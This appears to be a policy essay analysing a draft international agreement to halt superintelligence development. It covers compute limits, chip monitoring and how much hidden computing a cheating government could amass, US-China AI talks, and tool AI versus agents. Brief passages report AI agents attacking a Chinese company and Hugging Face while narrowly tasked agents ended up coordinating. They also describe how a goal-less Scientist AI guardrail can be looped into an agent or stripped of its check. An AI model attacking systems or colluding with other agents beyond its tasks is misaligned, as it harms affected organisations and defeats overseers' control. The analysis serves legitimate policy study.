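- A developer who plans to use between 10^22 and 10^24 must hand over the training code and data for review. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing.
- Smaller training runs need no permission.
- People may keep using models that already exist, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.
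- Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.
- Nobody may do research that would make general AI more capable or make the rules harder to verify.

The first limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. It is slightly below what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

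Governments would send the coalition a list of their monitored chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and supervise the destruction of old ones. Inspectors could check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, or rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

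The draft avoids some of the problems legislators have with defining superintelligence by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. Nobody has to prove what the violator intended or what the model could have become.

The draft doesn't prohibit AI that sets its own tasks and checks its own work. Its controls on research methods exclude methods that don't change a trained model, "such as prompting", so AutoGPT would be legal. Scher and colleagues instead want to keep the models used in such agents from becoming much more capable. A theorem prover that invented its own problems would need approval if its training used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but only because of the amount of computation.

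### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. On past trends, the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year.

At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations when the agreement starts would need about 10^22 a little over four years later. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. People could then train such a model without permission, on chips that nobody monitors. A single discovery could bring that date forward. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

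Proponents think the restriction can work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. These methods are more intrusive than counting chips. The restriction would also be harder to enforce if AI agents could do the research, because inspectors would have fewer people to interview.

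### How much a cheat could hide

Scher and colleagues also assess how easily governments could find secret data centres of various sizes. The table combines their assessment with the time each size of data centre would need to perform 10^24 operations, extrapolated from their figure of two years for 16 H100s.

| Number of H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach the limit of 10^24 operations |
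| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | About 4 months |
| 16 | Harder still, but allowed without monitoring | 2 years |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in under two weeks. With the methods of 2025, the resulting model would be roughly as good as ones people could already download, which would not be a catastrophe. A government that also had a secret research programme would be more worrying, because its hidden chips would become more useful every year as its methods improved. The chip rules therefore depend on the research rules, which are harder to verify.

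The agreement would also need to hold almost everywhere. People generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have built weapons. Scher and colleagues say that even one country's superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so an agreement on superintelligence with a comparable record would be a failure. The protocol against blinding laser weapons is a better precedent in one respect, because countries adopted it before the weapons came into general use. But it doesn't try to prevent anyone from ever making one, which an agreement on superintelligence would have to do.

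### Other objections to the draft

The United States and China would each have a veto over the coalition's technical body. If a new training method made the existing limits too high to be safe, the body's director could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved. Either country's inspectors could also withhold permission for any medium-sized training run, perhaps to protect a company at home. But it is hard to imagine either government joining without these powers.

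Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, but countries could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. If they attacked a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, enforcing the agreement could cause a war. Supporters would have to show, perhaps within days, that the danger from the project was greater.

Monitoring chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that a race would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that did what they wanted. But they also argue that companies are not on track to align a superintelligence. Their reply is therefore most persuasive to people more optimistic about alignment than they are.

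Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short to solve the technical problems. Some people hope that AI could shorten the wait by doing the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on, and that making them stronger adds to the danger.

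The most serious difficulty is that the draft may already be out of date. It relies on stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people run them, which would require more invasive inspections. METR estimates that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research considerably. People still direct that research, so models may not yet be able to automate enough of it to require such controls. But an agreement signed now would probably need to cover what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

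### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

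US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). China's public summary didn't list those subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after a warning.

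Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Each government would first need to make its companies report such incidents. Such a channel might have been useful in July if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company, but only after OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, which took more than a week.

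Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

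Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the closest the countries have come to the proposed ban, though it covers only one use of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments haven't explained how they would monitor compliance, and would still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough.

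Meanwhile, the United States is tightening limits on selling advanced chips to China and on renting them out through data centres abroad. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Even if that meeting goes well, letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would be a much larger step than setting up an incident hotline.

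### If only one country stopped

Opponents of a ban often say it would give China the lead in AI. Scher and colleagues largely agree for the case where a country acts alone. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how much longer any of these competitors would then need to reach superintelligence.

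Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, which might give the United States more time. But Chinese companies could improve their training methods, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to. Bessent also argues that America's lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Defenders don't necessarily need a model that sets its own goals, but a ban that stopped all advanced training would eventually weaken their defences.

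Sanders replied, in an Associated Press interview republished by the Los Angeles Times, that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports a joint ban more than a ban by one country, because Reagan didn't give up American missiles before Gorbachev agreed to give up Soviet ones. The treaty they signed in 1987 let each side inspect the other's sites, but missiles are much easier to recognise than a forbidden training method. The treaty also collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

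Another reply is that if Cohen is right about capable long-term planning agents, a country gains nothing by building one first, because it couldn't control the agent. But a government that believes this still has to worry about a rival that doesn't, because stopping its own companies removes only their share of the danger. If the leading developers are American, that share could be large for a while. So an American ban might be worth having temporarily during negotiations, even though it would be a poor permanent policy.

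### Whether tools are enough

The reader who commented on Balaji Srinivasan's essay expected very little loss from a ban, because AI would be "fabulously productive" within the ban's limits. People who worry about superintelligence have argued about a version of this claim since 2012. That year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting what he called tool AI.

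*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* gives the example of Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. A much more capable tool could identify the action that would best serve a goal, explain its reasoning and list alternatives, whereas an agent would take the action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that people might not understand an advanced plan well enough to judge it, however clearly the tool presented it. A user can see that a route goes through a lake, but might not notice a flaw in a 10,000-step plan to reorganise a bank.

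Gwern accepted that tool AIs might be safer than agents but doubted that people would limit themselves to them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons. An agent can act without waiting for a person, which is decisive in fields like high-speed trading. It can also become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. Competing developers would therefore keep turning their tools into agents.

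Gwern's first prediction has held up very well, since companies went from chatbots to coding agents within a few years. The evidence for the second is mixed. Language models acquired most of their early ability by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing anything, but developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which fits the prediction better. These pressures make a ban harder to keep. They are also evidence of what people would lose under one, because customers pay for agents when agents are more useful.

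### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could have very advanced AI without creating one powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources and time. One might suggest molecules for a new drug, another predict their side effects, and a third plan the experiments. Other services could develop better services, largely automating AI research without any single system pursuing a goal of its own.

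Developers build some products this way. Claude Code's /goal command, for instance, uses one model to do the work and a second to decide whether it is finished. But the models behind such products are usually general ones that can also do the other services' jobs. Connecting one service's output to the next one's input is also easy, and if the last service's output goes back to the first, the collection runs in a loop.

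The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had narrow, separate tasks but ended up working together, which is a further reason for doubt. Drexler's services would have less freedom than those agents, but the attack shows that a developer's intention is not enough to enforce separation.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors propose a more radical kind of tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data. Another would use what each theory implies to answer questions, giving more weight to theories that fit the data better.

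Suppose an agent's next action might cause serious harm. One theory has a 90% chance of being right and puts the risk at 0.1%. Another has a 10% chance of being right and puts it at 30%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, so a Scientist AI with a limit of 1% would block the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and might allow it.

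Bengio and his co-authors think such a system could help human scientists, act as a guardrail that vets other agents' actions, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. The last use would conflict with MIRI's draft, at least until the coalition lifted its restrictions.

They also suggest ways to stop the system from acquiring goals. One is to train it towards an objective that doesn't depend on its effects, so that it can't score higher by changing what happens. Another is to ask it only about hypothetical situations. If the system predicts that a bank will fail and customers hear about it, they may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Its operators could instead ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. Influencing the customers would then not improve the system's score.

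The paper sets out a research plan, not a finished system. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in initial funding, to build the system. Nobody will know how much usefulness a Scientist AI gives up for its safety until somebody can compare it with ordinary models on real scientific problems. A government that banned agents and counted on Scientist AI to supply the lost benefits would be taking a considerable risk.

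The other problem is that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop like AutoGPT's, even though the model itself has no goals. The user could ask it which action would be most likely to double a company's profits, have a program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again.

An agent built on Scientist AI might still be safer than Cohen's. A person would have typed in its goal, so an inspector could read it, and the model would have no reason to lie about the risks of its suggestions. A provider that kept the model on its own servers could also check each suggested action for harm and withhold dangerous ones, but someone who stole the model could remove that check. Scientist AI would therefore do more to prevent AI from developing dangerous goals than to stop people from giving it such goals.

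### What autonomy adds to output

The economic loss from a ban also depends on how much more people produce when agents work on their own. Most of the evidence comes from software development. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied organisations that used the coding tool Cursor. After its agent became the default in 2025, they merged 39% more code changes than the earlier trend in comparable organisations would have suggested. Developers had previously relied more on features that completed a few lines at a time, so this is a fair indication of what an agent adds. But people still decided which changes to merge, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of removing human review.

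More code changes don't always lead to more finished products. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data from over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes and completed 21% more tasks, but took 91% longer to review each change. Faros found no significant relationship between AI use and performance at the company level. Heavy users may differ from other teams in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of these differences.

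Developers are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up that METR reported in early 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, but the results were hard to interpret because many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Because the original study tested tools that are now old, it is more useful as a warning about self-reported gains than as a guide to today's agents.

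A team's output can grow more slowly than its code because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a new feature takes ten days, with four spent writing code, three reviewing it, and three deciding what customers need and trying the feature out with them. If agents write the code instantly, the feature takes six days and the team produces about 1.7 times as much as before. If agents also do all the reviewing instantly, it takes three days and the team produces about 3.3 times as much as before. In this example, a law that kept human review would halve the team's potential output, though some of the extra output would contain mistakes that a reviewer would have caught.

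Keeping a human check would probably do much less harm in drug development. Clinical trials often take years, because patients need time to respond and side effects take time to appear, so patients would hardly notice if an expert spent an extra week checking a drug that AI had designed. A ban that stopped better models from finding the drug at all would do far more harm.

A human check is harder to require in cyber defence, because an attacker's agents can act in seconds. A hospital that has to wake somebody before it disconnects a server may lose its data first. A law could let defensive agents take certain reversible actions, such as cutting a connection, without approval, but still require a person to approve any action that affects computers outside the hospital.
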